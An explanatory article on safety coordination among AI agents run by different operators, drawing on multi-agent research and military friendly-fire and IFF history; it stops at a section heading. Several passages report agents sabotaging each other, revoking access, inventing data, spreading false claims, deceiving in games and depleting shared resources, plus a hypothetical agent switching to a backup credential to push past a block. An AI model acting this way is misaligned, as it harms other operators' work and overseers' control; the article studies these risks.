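# Safety coordination among AI agents from different operators without a shared control plane

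## The problem: many operators, one environment, no common controller

Safety coordination among AI agents means arrangements that keep different organisations' agents from damaging each other's work or shared systems when no single party can control them all. Companies now give agents access to code repositories, cloud accounts and marketplaces, and agents from several companies often work in the same environment. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, predicts that such encounters will soon increase. Agents may eventually interact with each other more often than people do.

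*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) points out that many classical coordination schemes assume one coordinator that sees the whole system, knows every agent's objectives and can impose a joint plan. That assumption fails when separate companies design the agents and keep their objectives private. Deconfliction, a military term for arranging actions so that they do not interfere, is a more modest aim. It requires no common goal, so even competitors can do it.

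### Agents, operators and control planes

An agent is a software system built on an AI model that works in a loop: it plans a step, acts through tools such as a command line or a web service, observes the result and plans again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) do not count a system without this loop as an agent. The loop matters for safety because a blocked action becomes input to the next plan. A simple script that loses access stops with an error, but an agent may try again or look for another way in.

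The operator is the organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for the agent's actions. The resource owner is whoever owns the account, platform or data on which agents act, and may not run any agents.

A shared control plane is one system able to set permissions for, watch and stop every agent in an environment. Where one exists, it does five jobs:

- Permissions determine which agent may read, change or delete which resource.
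- Locks reserve a resource or a task for one agent while it works. An engineer at Anthropic who ran several Claude agents on one code repository had each agent take a lock, so that two would not attempt the same problem.
- Rate limits cap how many requests an agent may send, or how much computing it may use.
- Logs record which agent did what, and on whose instruction.
- A stop command ends an agent and every helper agent it has started. Without that second part, the helpers can go on running after the agent that launched them has gone.

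Locks are harder to get right than they look because operations on separate resources can still conflict. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CloudWeaver, an experimental coordination layer, and reports a test of it on Microsoft's Azure cloud with six operations from three sessions. Two of the sessions each wanted to add a separate subnet, a block of network addresses, to the same virtual network, but Azure allows only one change to that network at a time. The six operations took 33.03 seconds when run one at a time. Running every operation that seemed ready at once took 18.33 seconds, but Azure rejected one of the two subnet requests. CloudWeaver locked the parent network, let unrelated work continue, and completed all six operations in 25.55 seconds.

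The trial covered only six operations, so the timings will not generalise, but the rejected request is a useful result. Neither session could detect the conflict from its own task, but the layer could because it held a map of the dependencies between resources. When CloudWeaver refuses a request, it also reports which resource is in dispute and what the other session intends to do. Without such a layer, the agent receives only the cloud provider's error message and has to guess the cause.

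*OpenKedge* (2026), a design for a similar layer, gives a rule for what to refuse. Each agent submits a proposal, which the layer translates into a set of facts that would hold if the proposal were carried out. Two proposals conflict if and only if they touch overlapping resources and either require facts that cannot both be true or lead to incompatible changes. All other pairs may go ahead together. The rule protects only against agents that submit their proposals to the layer.

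### Two companies in one cloud account

A customer rents servers from a cloud provider and hires company A to maintain them. A's agent installs updates and replaces failing machines. The customer also hires company B to defend the account, and B's agent looks for signs of intrusion and responds to attacks.

One night A's agent starts an urgent update and uses administrator credentials to log in to forty servers within a few minutes. This matches the pattern of an intruder using stolen credentials, so B's agent disables them. The update stops halfway, leaving some servers on the new version, some on the old, and a few out of service. A's agent has instructions to finish the update, so it switches to a backup credential, which looks to B's agent like stronger evidence of an attack.

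Both agents have done what their operators built them to do. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), which commissioned the Gradient study, makes the general point in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*: a system of individually safe and reliable agents is not necessarily safe and reliable.

The customer, as resource owner, holds part of a control plane. It can grant and withdraw access to the account and read the log of changes. But it runs neither agent, so it cannot see why B's agent judged the logins hostile or what A's agent will try next. It can shut either agent out of the account but cannot stop it from running, and the agent may be working for other customers too. Shutting out B's agent during a real attack would also leave the account undefended.

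The common agent protocols do not cover agents that answer to different parties and share a workspace with no coordinator above them. *MPAC* (2026), a proposal for a new protocol, describes the two best known. The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to its tools, and Agent2Agent lets a coordinating agent delegate work to others. As an example of the case they leave out, *MPAC* describes two engineers' agents editing one repository, where the worst outcome is a merged program that looks plausible but is internally inconsistent.

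### Three settings, and what each one takes away

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, no one controls all the agents, but several operators follow rules that they have all agreed to or that a platform requires for entry. In an open environment, agents interact with no agreed rules and no governing authority. The table applies this scheme to the five jobs of a control plane.

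| Job | One organisation governs | Operators share agreed rules | Nobody governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Set centrally for every agent | Each operator sets its own, within limits the agreement may require | Each operator sets its own |
| Locks | Bind every agent | Bind agents on the shared platform | Voluntary |
| Rate limits | Apply to each agent and to the total | Quotas on the shared platform, operators' own caps elsewhere | Operators cap only their own agents |
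| Logs | One record can cover the whole chain of actions | Separate records, which need shared identities to join up | Own records only, and an entry about a stranger may lead to nobody |
| Stop command | Reaches every agent and its helpers | Reaches the operator's own agents; the platform can suspend others | Reaches the operator's own agents only |

The move to agreed rules also means that an operator can no longer undo its agent's actions alone once the agent has placed an order with another company or handed over data, and contracts and courts work at human speed. Authority also becomes harder to prove. Agents send each other structured messages, but according to *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), no shared layer confirms that the requesting agent had authority to act or that its instructions arrived unaltered. A federated arrangement can provide some of this confirmation.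 Reid and colleagues propose that each operator sign the records of its own agents' actions, which commits the operator to the records' accuracy but does not prove that the actions took place.

Without agreed rules, even an agent's identity is uncertain. An agent that has behaved badly can return under a new name, and one agent can pose as many. No single operator can halt a failure that spreads through a registry or identity service that many companies depend on. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that pause trading after a sharp fall, but Reid and colleagues found no standards body that had brought operators together to build an equivalent across platforms. The legal protection for an operator that triggered such a halt is also unclear.

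The cloud account could belong to either of the last two settings. If the customer's contracts with A and B include common rules for agents, the arrangement is federated, with the customer setting the terms. If neither contract mentions the other company, A's and B's agents share the customer's account without rules for dealing with each other. An organisation can also drift into a harder setting. Reid and colleagues warn that when a customer or supplier starts using an agent to deal with a service built for humans, the system contains an agent that the organisation does not govern.

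### Four kinds of harm

*Incompatible actions on one thing.* Li and colleagues describe two agents working on the same virtual machine, a server that exists only as software. One intends to delete it for good, and the other intends to delete it and build a replacement. If the replacing agent deletes the machine first, the other agent's deletion fails, and that agent keeps retrying until it destroys the replacement. If the other agent deletes the machine first, the replacing agent finds it gone and rebuilds it. The order in which the requests arrive determines which party's intention is lost. In the cloud account, the same harm would follow if A's agent replaced a server that B's agent was preserving as evidence.

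More agents make this more likely, even inside one company. In an interview for *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be 'Very Ugly'* (Alspach, 2026), Netskope security chief James Robinson asked what happens when six agents respond to one incident, such as an employee's report of a suspicious email.

An agent may treat a harmless agent as a threat, as B's agent does to A's. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which set three copies of one model to move the same program into three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. Over four hours, all the models it tested quickly treated the others as deliberate saboteurs and sabotaged them in turn. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reported that they shut down each other's processes and revoked each other's access. Some later wrote apologies,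 arranged a truce and asked a human to step in.

Anthropic gave these agents goals that could not all be achieved, so the experiment cannot show how often such fights would break out in ordinary work. It does show how readily the models interpret a collision as an attack. A's and B's agents have compatible goals, so a fight between them would be even more wasteful.

Agents also commonly make the opposite error and trust deceivers. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the hidden deceiver won 70% of games, though the game is roughly even among competent human players. They therefore advise treating every unknown agent in an open environment as possibly hostile. That advice is sound for deciding whose instructions to follow, but using it to decide which agents to cut off would cause the same harm as in the cloud example.

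*Overuse of a shared resource.* Reid and colleagues describe agents that share a daily allowance of paid requests to an outside service. Each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task, so the allowance runs out early and all the agents stall, including those that used little. They also cite GovSim, a simulation in which language models harvest a renewable stock such as a fishery or pasture. Under neutral instructions, the models quickly exhausted the stock in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. Restraint by one operator does not help much, because less careful operators take what it leaves. In the cloud account, the scarce resource might be the provider's cap on processors in a region. If B's agent reaches the cap by copying dozens of servers to examine them, A's agent cannot start replacements.

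Errors can spread between operators. Suppose B's agent wrongly adds the address of A's maintenance system to a shared list of attackers, and security agents at other companies block it. A's agent then loses access to customers who have never dealt with B. Something similar happened on a small scale in a public experiment called AI Village, where one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people told them that it did not exist. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) also reports that agents passed damaging false claims about others from one to the next.

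Using models from different developers offers only partial protection. The AI Village agents already came from several companies. Reid and colleagues also cite a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two of those models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) instead divides failures by the agents' incentives into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination and conflict can each produce any of the four harms. Collusion is a different problem that deconfliction does not address, because the agents already coordinate well but harm outsiders, as when pricing agents settle on high prices.

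### Why look at joint fires and airspace

Companies seldom publish their agents' failures. Reid and colleagues found that public incident databases capture mainly the dramatic cases, while subtler ones are known only to the firms that discover them. Anyone who wants to know which coordination measures work, and how they fail, therefore has to look at fields with longer records. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026) draws on financial markets, autonomous vehicles and legal systems.

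Two other fields, joint fires and civil airspace, come closer to the cloud example. Joint fires are artillery, missile and air strikes by several forces in one operation. Each force has its own commanders, sensors and radios, and a mistake about who is in the target area can kill allies. The forces use measures such as lines on a map that mark where a unit may fire without asking. In civil airspace, many operators fly aircraft in the same space. Reid and colleagues point out that the flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine, even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because the countries follow a common framework from the International Civil Aviation Organization. In newer systems for drones, operators exchange flight plans directly.

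Military operations and aviation have advantages that software agents lack. A joint force has a commander with authority over all its units, and a state can ground an aircraft. An aircraft also has only one position at a time and cannot copy itself. A measure that has worked well in aviation may therefore depend on conditions that don't hold for agents in a cloud account.

### Five questions for every measure

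The same five questions test whether a measure can carry over. A simple measure to try them on is a lock that an agent must hold before it changes a server.

1. Who needs authority to set it? A lock binds only if someone can refuse changes from an agent that does not hold it. In the cloud account the customer or the provider could do that. A and B could not impose it on each other.
2. What must each party be able to perceive? Each agent must be able to find out that the lock exists and what it covers. The Azure trial shows that the second part is harder, since two apparently separate subnets needed one lock between them.
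3. Does it hold if one party stays out? A lock that the provider enforces on every request does. If the lock is only a note that agents have agreed to respect, one agent that never reads it can make it worthless.
4. Is it fast enough? Software can grant a lock in well under a second. But B's agent cannot wait an hour for an update to finish while an intruder copies data, so the lock needs an override, and someone has to decide who may use it.
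5. What happens when it fails? If A's agent crashes while holding the lock, the server stays closed to B's agent as well, perhaps during an attack. An expiry time solves that, but a slow update may then lose its protection halfway through.

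## Finding where accidents are likely: what friendly-fire records show

An operator needs to know where its agents are most likely to clash with another operator's before it chooses a safety measure. Armed forces have studied the same question for friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces and is also called fratricide. Published rates range from under 2% of casualties to 24% of deaths. Military writers agree more about where and when it happens, which is near the boundaries between units, in poor visibility and early in a campaign.

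### How often forces hit their own side

*Amicicide* (Shrader, 1982) collects 269 incidents from twentieth-century wars, most involving US forces in the Second World War and Vietnam. The incidents killed or wounded nearly 4,000 people. Shrader estimated that friendly fire accounts for "something less than 2 percent of all casualties in battle", and American officers quoted that figure for a decade.

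Shrader based the estimate on only a few clues rather than on the 269 incidents, because nobody knows what fraction of all incidents they represent. A French general's claim about the First World War implied that friendly fire caused 1.5% of French casualties. Two of the first hundred Americans wounded in Korea were victims of their own side. In Vietnam, the Army classified 2.85% of hostile deaths as "misadventure", a category it did not explain.

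Sa'adah (1992), in *Friendly Fire*, traced the French claim to a 1915 survey of hospitals behind the front, where French shells had caused 2.2% of the artillery wounds. The general thought this figure was far too low and used it because nobody would dispute it. Shrader later told a newspaper that his own figure was not scientifically derived.

Better evidence comes from casualty surveys, in which investigators examine every casualty of a defined fight and try to establish who caused each wound. Steinweg reviewed these surveys and other medical records in *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* (1994) and estimated that friendly fire caused 10 to 15% of casualties. The table gives the main counts. Those for the 1991 Gulf War are from *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress.

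| Fight | Group counted | Victims of friendly fire | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 killed and wounded | 49 | 14% | Sa'adah |
| Bougainville, February–April 1944 | 1,778 killed and wounded | 209 | 12% | Sa'adah |
| Bougainville, autopsies only | 91 killed | 22 | 24% | Sa'adah |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 killed and wounded | Estimated from weapon type | 11% | Sa'adah |
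| Panama, 1989 | 23 killed | 3 | 13% | Steinweg |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 148 killed | 35 | 24% | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 615 killed and wounded | 107 | 17% | Office of Technology Assessment |

The Vietnam figure is the least certain. It is based on wounds from four types of weapon that the enemy was unlikely to have, including the M16 rifle, and leaves out grenades and mortars. But the Viet Cong did capture some M16s. Steinweg cites a companion study of eleven deaths from M16 bullets, in which four were recorded as friendly fire, one was attributed to an enemy sniper, and six were unexplained. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 11%.

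Steinweg's range has much better support than Shrader's 2%, but it is not a fixed rate for all wars. The three surveys from 1943 and 1944 all cover jungle fighting, where friend and enemy were often close together. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that nobody can determine the overall frequency, but that 2% is almost certainly too low.

### Why one war can produce several rates

Friendly fire's share of casualties depends on which casualties are counted. In the Gulf War it accounted for 24% of the dead, 15% of the wounded and 17% of both together. The choice matters even more for Iraq in 2003. Between 21 March and 30 April, friendly fire killed 6 of the 33 British service members who died (18%) and 19 of the 139 Americans (14%). Those totals include accidents, which killed more of the British than the enemy did. Among deaths from enemy or friendly fire alone, the gap is much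 wider, at 6 of 14 for the British (43%) and 19 of 109 for the Americans (17%).

The friendly-fire share of deaths also rises when the enemy does little damage. Iraqi forces and other hostile causes killed 113 Americans in the 1991 war. If they had killed 1,000, the 35 friendly-fire deaths would have made up about 3% of the total instead of 24%, even though American troops would have made just as many mistakes.

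For this reason the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL) prefers to compare mistakes with successful attacks. CALL's *Introduction and Historical Perspective* (1992) compares the 107 American victims with at least 20,000 Iraqi casualties and gets a rate well under 1%. Steinweg objects that an Iraqi soldier bombed 200 miles behind the lines was never a target for American ground troops and does not belong in their total. Sa'adah objects more fundamentally that nobody can count enemy casualties completely, so a rate that depends on them will encourage dishonest reports. An operator of AI agents is better placed to get a complete count, because software can log every action.

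The count of victims is no more reliable than the total. Shrader lists reasons a commander might not report a case, such as fear for the unit's reputation or concern for morale, and often the commander never knows. After the Korean War, Army clerks recorded each casualty on a punch card with about fifty fields, but according to Steinweg, none showed whether the fire was friendly. Even good surveys count a wound of uncertain origin as hostile or unknown.

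Counts of friendly fire tend to rise when weapons leave a trace. After night battles off Guadalcanal, the crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* found nineteen hits from shells containing green dye, the colour another American cruiser used to mark its shots. In the Gulf War only American forces fired depleted uranium, so inspectors could test a wrecked tank for it to check whether American fire had hit it. Similar checks might have revealed more friendly fire in Vietnam. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991) reports that Charles Hawkins, a former company commander, reviewed four months of casualty reports from one battalion there and attributed more than 13% of its losses to friendly fire.

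The figure also depends on what counts as friendly fire. The surgeon who surveyed New Georgia and Burma reported 18%. Sa'adah got 14% from the same case notes by excluding accidents, such as a soldier shooting himself while cleaning a weapon.

The US percentage for the Gulf War covers only the 107 American victims. It leaves out 22 British troops whom American attacks killed or wounded. This omission matters especially for agents from different companies, because an operator that records only damage to its own work will likewise miss the damage its agents do to others.

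### Boundaries, darkness and first contact

Twelve of the fifteen Army incidents that CALL examined from the Gulf War involved vehicles firing directly at other vehicles, and in four of those the fire crossed the boundary between two task forces. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that friendly fire between neighbouring units seems to become more likely the further apart they are in the chain of command, and agents from two companies have no common chain of command.

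Shrader describes a case on Guam in August 1944 that shows how a boundary between units can lead to friendly fire. An Army patrol with a tank set out to make contact with the neighboring Marines. The soldiers expected friendly positions to show red smoke. The Marines knew that a patrol was coming but apparently didn't know about the smoke. The patrol had already broken through two Japanese roadblocks, so it mistook the Marines' roadblock for a third and opened fire. The shooting wounded seven Marines before their captain stopped it by running down the road and waving his helmet.

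Four days later, two American battalions on the same island each came under mortar fire from the other's direction. Each reported a Japanese counterattack and fired back, which convinced the other that the attack was real. In the cloud account, switching to a backup credential starts the same loop between A's and B's agents.

A third party can sometimes break the loop. In the Dominican Republic in 1965, two American companies at opposite ends of a bridge fought each other until both commanders called the same artillery battalion for support. The battalion had no better view of the bridge, but it heard from both sides. In the cloud account, the customer or the cloud provider could do the same if A and B both reported to it.

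Darkness and bad weather have a less uniform effect. Of the 58 ground incidents in Shrader's collection, 27 happened in reduced visibility and 18 in normal visibility; for the rest, visibility is unknown. For artillery the figures were 25 and 29, so visibility made no clear difference. All but one of the twelve vehicle incidents in the Gulf happened at night. These numbers are hard to interpret because no one knows how much of the fighting took place in the dark.

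The best-known case of friendly fire among inexperienced troops is the landing on Kiska, an island off Alaska, in August 1943. Some 35,000 American and Canadian troops, most of them new to combat, came ashore in fog expecting fierce resistance, but the Japanese had already left. After two days, 28 of the troops were dead and 50 wounded. Steinweg treats all the casualties as friendly fire, but Shrader notes that abandoned mines and booby traps killed four of the men. By either account, most of the dead were killed by fellow soldiers who expected an enemy and mistook any movement for one.

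Sa'adah found no evidence in the surveys that friendly fire declines overall as troops gain experience, although the Pentagon told Congress after the Gulf War to expect fewer such incidents as troops gained battle experience. An operator has good reason to take extra care in first encounters, but much less reason to drop its precautions after a month without incidents.

### How weapons and causes changed

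Aircraft attacking ground troops accounted for 37% of Shrader's incidents, artillery for 36%, ground troops firing on each other for 22%, and anti-aircraft fire for 5%. In the Gulf War, by contrast, vehicles caused most of the Army's incidents, and artillery caused one, when a shell burst too early and killed a soldier.

Better navigation and communication had made artillery easier to control, and the Iraqi retreat kept most shelling away from American troops. Meanwhile, tank crews could hit targets they could not identify through their sights, and they often fired based on where they believed friendly units were. A list of danger points therefore goes out of date as capabilities change. An agent is in much the same position as those tank crews if it gains permission to disable accounts across a whole company but has no better way to tell who uses them.

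Shrader also sorted the 58 ground incidents by main cause. He attributed 26 to poor coordination, 15 to misidentification and 11 to inexperience or lack of fire discipline, and could not classify the other six. Many of the coordination cases also involved misidentification. By contrast, CALL lists the major contributors as poor identification and not knowing where friendly forces are.

Much of that disagreement comes from trying to assign each accident a single cause. A typical accident takes several errors in a row. For example, a unit takes a wrong turn, its radio fails, a neighbour mistakes it for the enemy, and a gunner fires without checking. An investigator can blame any of these errors. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the congressional study, points out that two different remedies might each prevent 75% of accidents, because many accidents could be prevented by either one. In one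 computer simulation of land combat, friendly fire disappeared when every unit had perfect knowledge of the battlefield, and also when units lacked that knowledge but could identify every target perfectly.

Advance notice of the update could have prevented the accident in the cloud account, and so could a reliable way to recognise A's agent. A rule requiring B's agent to ask before disabling an administrator's credentials would also have helped. An incident report that lists "misidentification" as the only cause would obscure two of these three remedies. It is more useful to list every point where one more piece of information would have stopped the accident, and then start with the remedy that takes the least work.

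### What training centres add

Training centres can record shots that nobody can count in a war. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, weapons fire coded laser pulses, and sensors register what type of weapon hit which target. Computers store the results and can match many shots, including misses, to both shooter and target.

CALL and Steinweg both draw on studies of these records from 1986 to 1990, but they report the results differently. CALL says that up to 10.9% of attempted engagements were against friendly forces under some conditions. Steinweg gives 11% as the average, with 5.6% for one type of defence and 25.4% for deliberate attacks. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but in both accounts the risk is higher when attacking than when defending.

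According to CALL, the rate of friendly fire in the same data was three times as high in attack as in defence, but defenders fired so much more that the number of victims was nearly the same. For example, 15% of 100 hits and 5% of 300 hits both come to 15. Someone with only a list of accidents couldn't see the difference in rate and would judge attack and defence equally dangerous.

A RAND Corporation study, which the Office of Technology Assessment summarises, examined 83 mock battles and asked what information would have prevented each of the 18 cases of direct fire on friendly vehicles. In half of them, the shooter needed only to know where a neighbouring unit was. In another third, the shooter needed the position of a single isolated vehicle. Only the remaining sixth, where friendly and opposing vehicles were close together, required a device that could tell one from the other. If agents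 resemble tanks in this way, sharing plans and locations would prevent more accidents than better identification alone. But eighteen cases on open desert are weak evidence, and early results from a centre in Germany suggested that misidentification mattered more there.

RAND also found large differences between units. The best task forces hit their own side with artillery in a quarter of their battles, while some others did so in every battle. Friendly fire later fell by about 40% at a second American centre, for light infantry. Observers credited commanders who had become stricter about confirming that a target area was clear. The observers had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

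Exercises have their own distortions. The lasers that simulate gunfire do not pass through thick dust, where mistakes are most likely, and soldiers do not fear for their lives. The resident opposing force is also so skilled that it inflicts heavy losses, which makes the friendly-fire share look small. Steinweg also warns that the Army's three centres calculated their results in different ways, so readers cannot compare them directly. The centre in Germany published raw totals without the figures needed to calculate a rate.

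### What accident records leave out

In one Gulf War encounter, an American tank unit had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more vehicles appeared, heading the same way. They carried American scouts who had gotten lost, but the unit had confirmed by radio that all friendly forces were behind it. A gunner called out to hold fire when he noticed that the vehicles' wheels glowed on his thermal sight, as those of American infantry vehicles do.

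This case was published, but most encounters in which nobody fires leave no record, so the files hold many examples of measures that failed and few of measures that worked. The Guam incident shows that a smoke signal is useless if one side does not know it, but not how many other patrols such signals protected. Later in 1944, Allied troops in Germany marked their lines with bright panels, balloons and red smoke before a heavy bombing raid, and the bombing went well. Without a count of such successes, nobody can calculate how often a signal works.

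Accident records also leave out the harm caused by holding fire. During a night battle in the Pacific in 1942, an American admiral ordered his ships to stop firing because he feared they were hitting each other. The pause lasted four minutes and greatly helped the Japanese. Similarly, an agent that never disables a credential will avoid cutting off friendly agents but will also fail to stop intruders. An operator that judges its rules only by how often agents clash will make them too strict.

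The public record for AI agents is weaker still. The incident databases that Reid and colleagues describe tend to miss the subtler cases. They also list only harms, not encounters that ended well, so they cannot show what share of encounters between different operators' agents end in a clash. Much of the detailed evidence on how agents treat each other comes from experiments, such as Anthropic's test with three agents in one program. Like exercises at a training centre, experiments can show what goes wrong and why, but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

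Clashes between operators are also easy to record wrongly. In the cloud account, A would log a failed update, while B would log that its agent had stopped an intruder and count the accident as a success. Someone reading only one of the logs could not tell that two legitimate agents had clashed. Similarly, a battalion under fire from its neighbour may record an enemy attack.

### What an operator should write down

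An operator first needs a list of its boundaries, meaning every resource that its agent can change and that another party's agent can also change, read or block. For A and B, these include the forty servers, the administrator credentials and the provider's cap on processors. The list should also cover indirect contact, such as through a shared list of suspicious addresses. A log that does not identify who made a change is the agents' equivalent of fog, so resources with such logs deserve more attention.

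A second list should cover first encounters. Judging by Kiska, it should include any occasion when an agent expects an enemy and has never met its neighbours. A new customer account counts, as does a change that makes a familiar agent behave differently, such as a new model or wider permissions. B might let its agent send alerts but not block automatically until it has seen A's agent complete one update. The customer would have to accept slower defence during that period.

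The operator should then log encounters, including those that end well. A useful entry would contain:

- the time and the resource involved
- what the agent observed, and who or what it took the other party to be
- what it did, including any action that it prepared and then cancelled
- what the other party turned out to be, once someone has checked

A near miss is either a cancelled action or one that went ahead against the wrong party but did no damage, such as an attempt to disable a credential that had already expired. Both kinds reveal the same errors as accidents and are probably more common than accidents.

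The operator can use such a log to calculate the rate of clashes per encounter. Suppose A's agent meets other agents 4,000 times a month in established accounts and clashes with them four times. In new accounts it has 50 encounters and two clashes. The established accounts produce twice as many clashes, but an encounter in a new account is forty times as likely to lead to one. Two clashes are too few for a precise rate, but they are enough reason to investigate new accounts first.

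The last item on the list, checking who the other party was, takes the most work. Sa'adah's distinction between surveys and incident reports applies here. If B investigates only the cases that look suspicious or bring a complaint, its count of mistakes will be a minimum. For a better estimate, it could trace every credential its agent disabled in one week, including those that seemed clearly to be attacks. Some will lead to A or to another customer's supplier, and B can confirm those only if the other company answers and can recognise its own agent in the log.

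## Identifying the other agents and their operators

When B traces a disabled credential after the fact, people can take a week to compare logs, but an agent about to disable one needs to know first who is using it. Armed forces automated a similar check for aircraft decades ago with identification friend or foe (IFF), which can identify friendly aircraft but not hostile ones. Several of the worst recent accidents happened after a friendly aircraft went unidentified.

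### A coded question and a coded reply

IFF works in five steps:

1. A radar detects an object and starts a track, a running record of its position, course and speed. The track does not show whose aircraft it is.
2. An interrogator, a transmitter that works with the radar, sends a coded question towards the object.
3. A transponder, a radio set on the aircraft, receives the question and automatically sends a coded reply.
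4. The interrogator checks the reply against the code in force. Western forces change their codes on a schedule, as The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) explains, so both sides must have loaded the current ones.
5. A computer matches the reply to the radar track. If this step fails, a friendly aircraft can answer correctly and still appear on the screen as unknown.

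A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy without the current code cannot produce one. A contact with no valid reply may be an enemy, or a friend with a broken transponder or an outdated code. The interrogator may also be at fault if it has failed, lacks the right codes or cannot match replies to tracks.

### How much silence proves

Suppose 5% of contacts are hostile and never reply, and the rest are friends who reply 98% of the time. Out of 1,000 contacts, 50 hostile ones and 19 friends (2% of 950) will be silent. The probability that a silent contact is hostile is therefore 50/69, or 72%.

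Now suppose that a fault cuts the friends' reply rate to 60%. There are still 50 silent enemies, but now there are 380 silent friends, so the probability falls to 50/430, or 12%. In general, if *h* is the hostile share of contacts and *r* is the rate at which friends reply, then:

probability that a silent contact is hostile = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*))

| Friends that reply | Silent enemies per 1,000 contacts | Silent friends per 1,000 contacts | Chance that a silent contact is hostile |
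|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 98% | 50 | 19 | 72% |
| 90% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 60% | 50 | 380 | 12% |

A crew that does not know about the fault will keep using the 72% figure. If its rule is to fire whenever a contact is more likely than not to be an enemy, it will fire on all 430 silent contacts, 380 of which are friendly. Under the same rule, a crew that knows about the fault will hold its fire.

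Crews also consider how a contact behaves, which can make the error worse. Suppose enemies are ten times as likely as friends to fly straight at the ship. For a silent contact on that course, the odds of an enemy rise from 50:380 to 500:380, or a probability of 57%. A crew that still assumes the 98% reply rate will calculate 500:19, or 96%, and feel almost certain.

A crew can notice the fault by counting silent contacts. If it expects 69 in every 1,000 contacts to be silent and gets 430, it should suspect its own equipment. The fault is harder to notice during an attack, when many real enemies may arrive together.

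### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, and an American jet attacked a Patriot battery.

The first loss was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent it an identification query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

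The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found problems at both ends of the identification exchange. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that was not shown in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the transponder before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission.

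The battery could interrogate aircraft in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. Some of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, which may explain why it lacked the codes. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure would presumably have stopped the Tornado from replying in either mode.

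The Patriot computer also counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. Its other criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq might have. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but it didn't help a crew that didn't know about the failure.

On 25 March an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, according to FlightGlobal (2004). On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study (Hawley, 2007), reports that the system had mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. American Patriot units engaged eleven targets in the campaign, of which nine were enemy missiles and two were friendly aircraft.

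Investigators disagreed about how much to blame IFF. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, held that the transponder failure had caused the Tornado's misidentification. CENTCOM also found that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack, but listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors. According to Hawley, tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not reflect this and taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

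The broader explanations are more convincing, because a dead transponder explains why nothing corrected the computer's error but not why the computer mistook an aircraft for a missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. It also noted that enemies were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. If 98% of friendly aircraft had replied, about 80 would still have been silent for each enemy missile, so a target that didn't reply would have had about a 1% chance of being an enemy. For that chance to exceed 50%, friendly aircraft would have had to reply more than 99.97% of the time.

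This calculation is simplified, because a battery may observe the same aircraft many times and also measures its speed and course. But it shows why even a good identification system produces mostly false alarms when nearly every aircraft is friendly. Most software agents in a company's cloud account are also there legitimately.

The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange a challenge and a reply with a control authority after take-off, which would test the whole exchange under real conditions. He also recommended that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure, so that the crew would know when their aircraft could no longer be identified.

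### USS Gettysburg in December 2024

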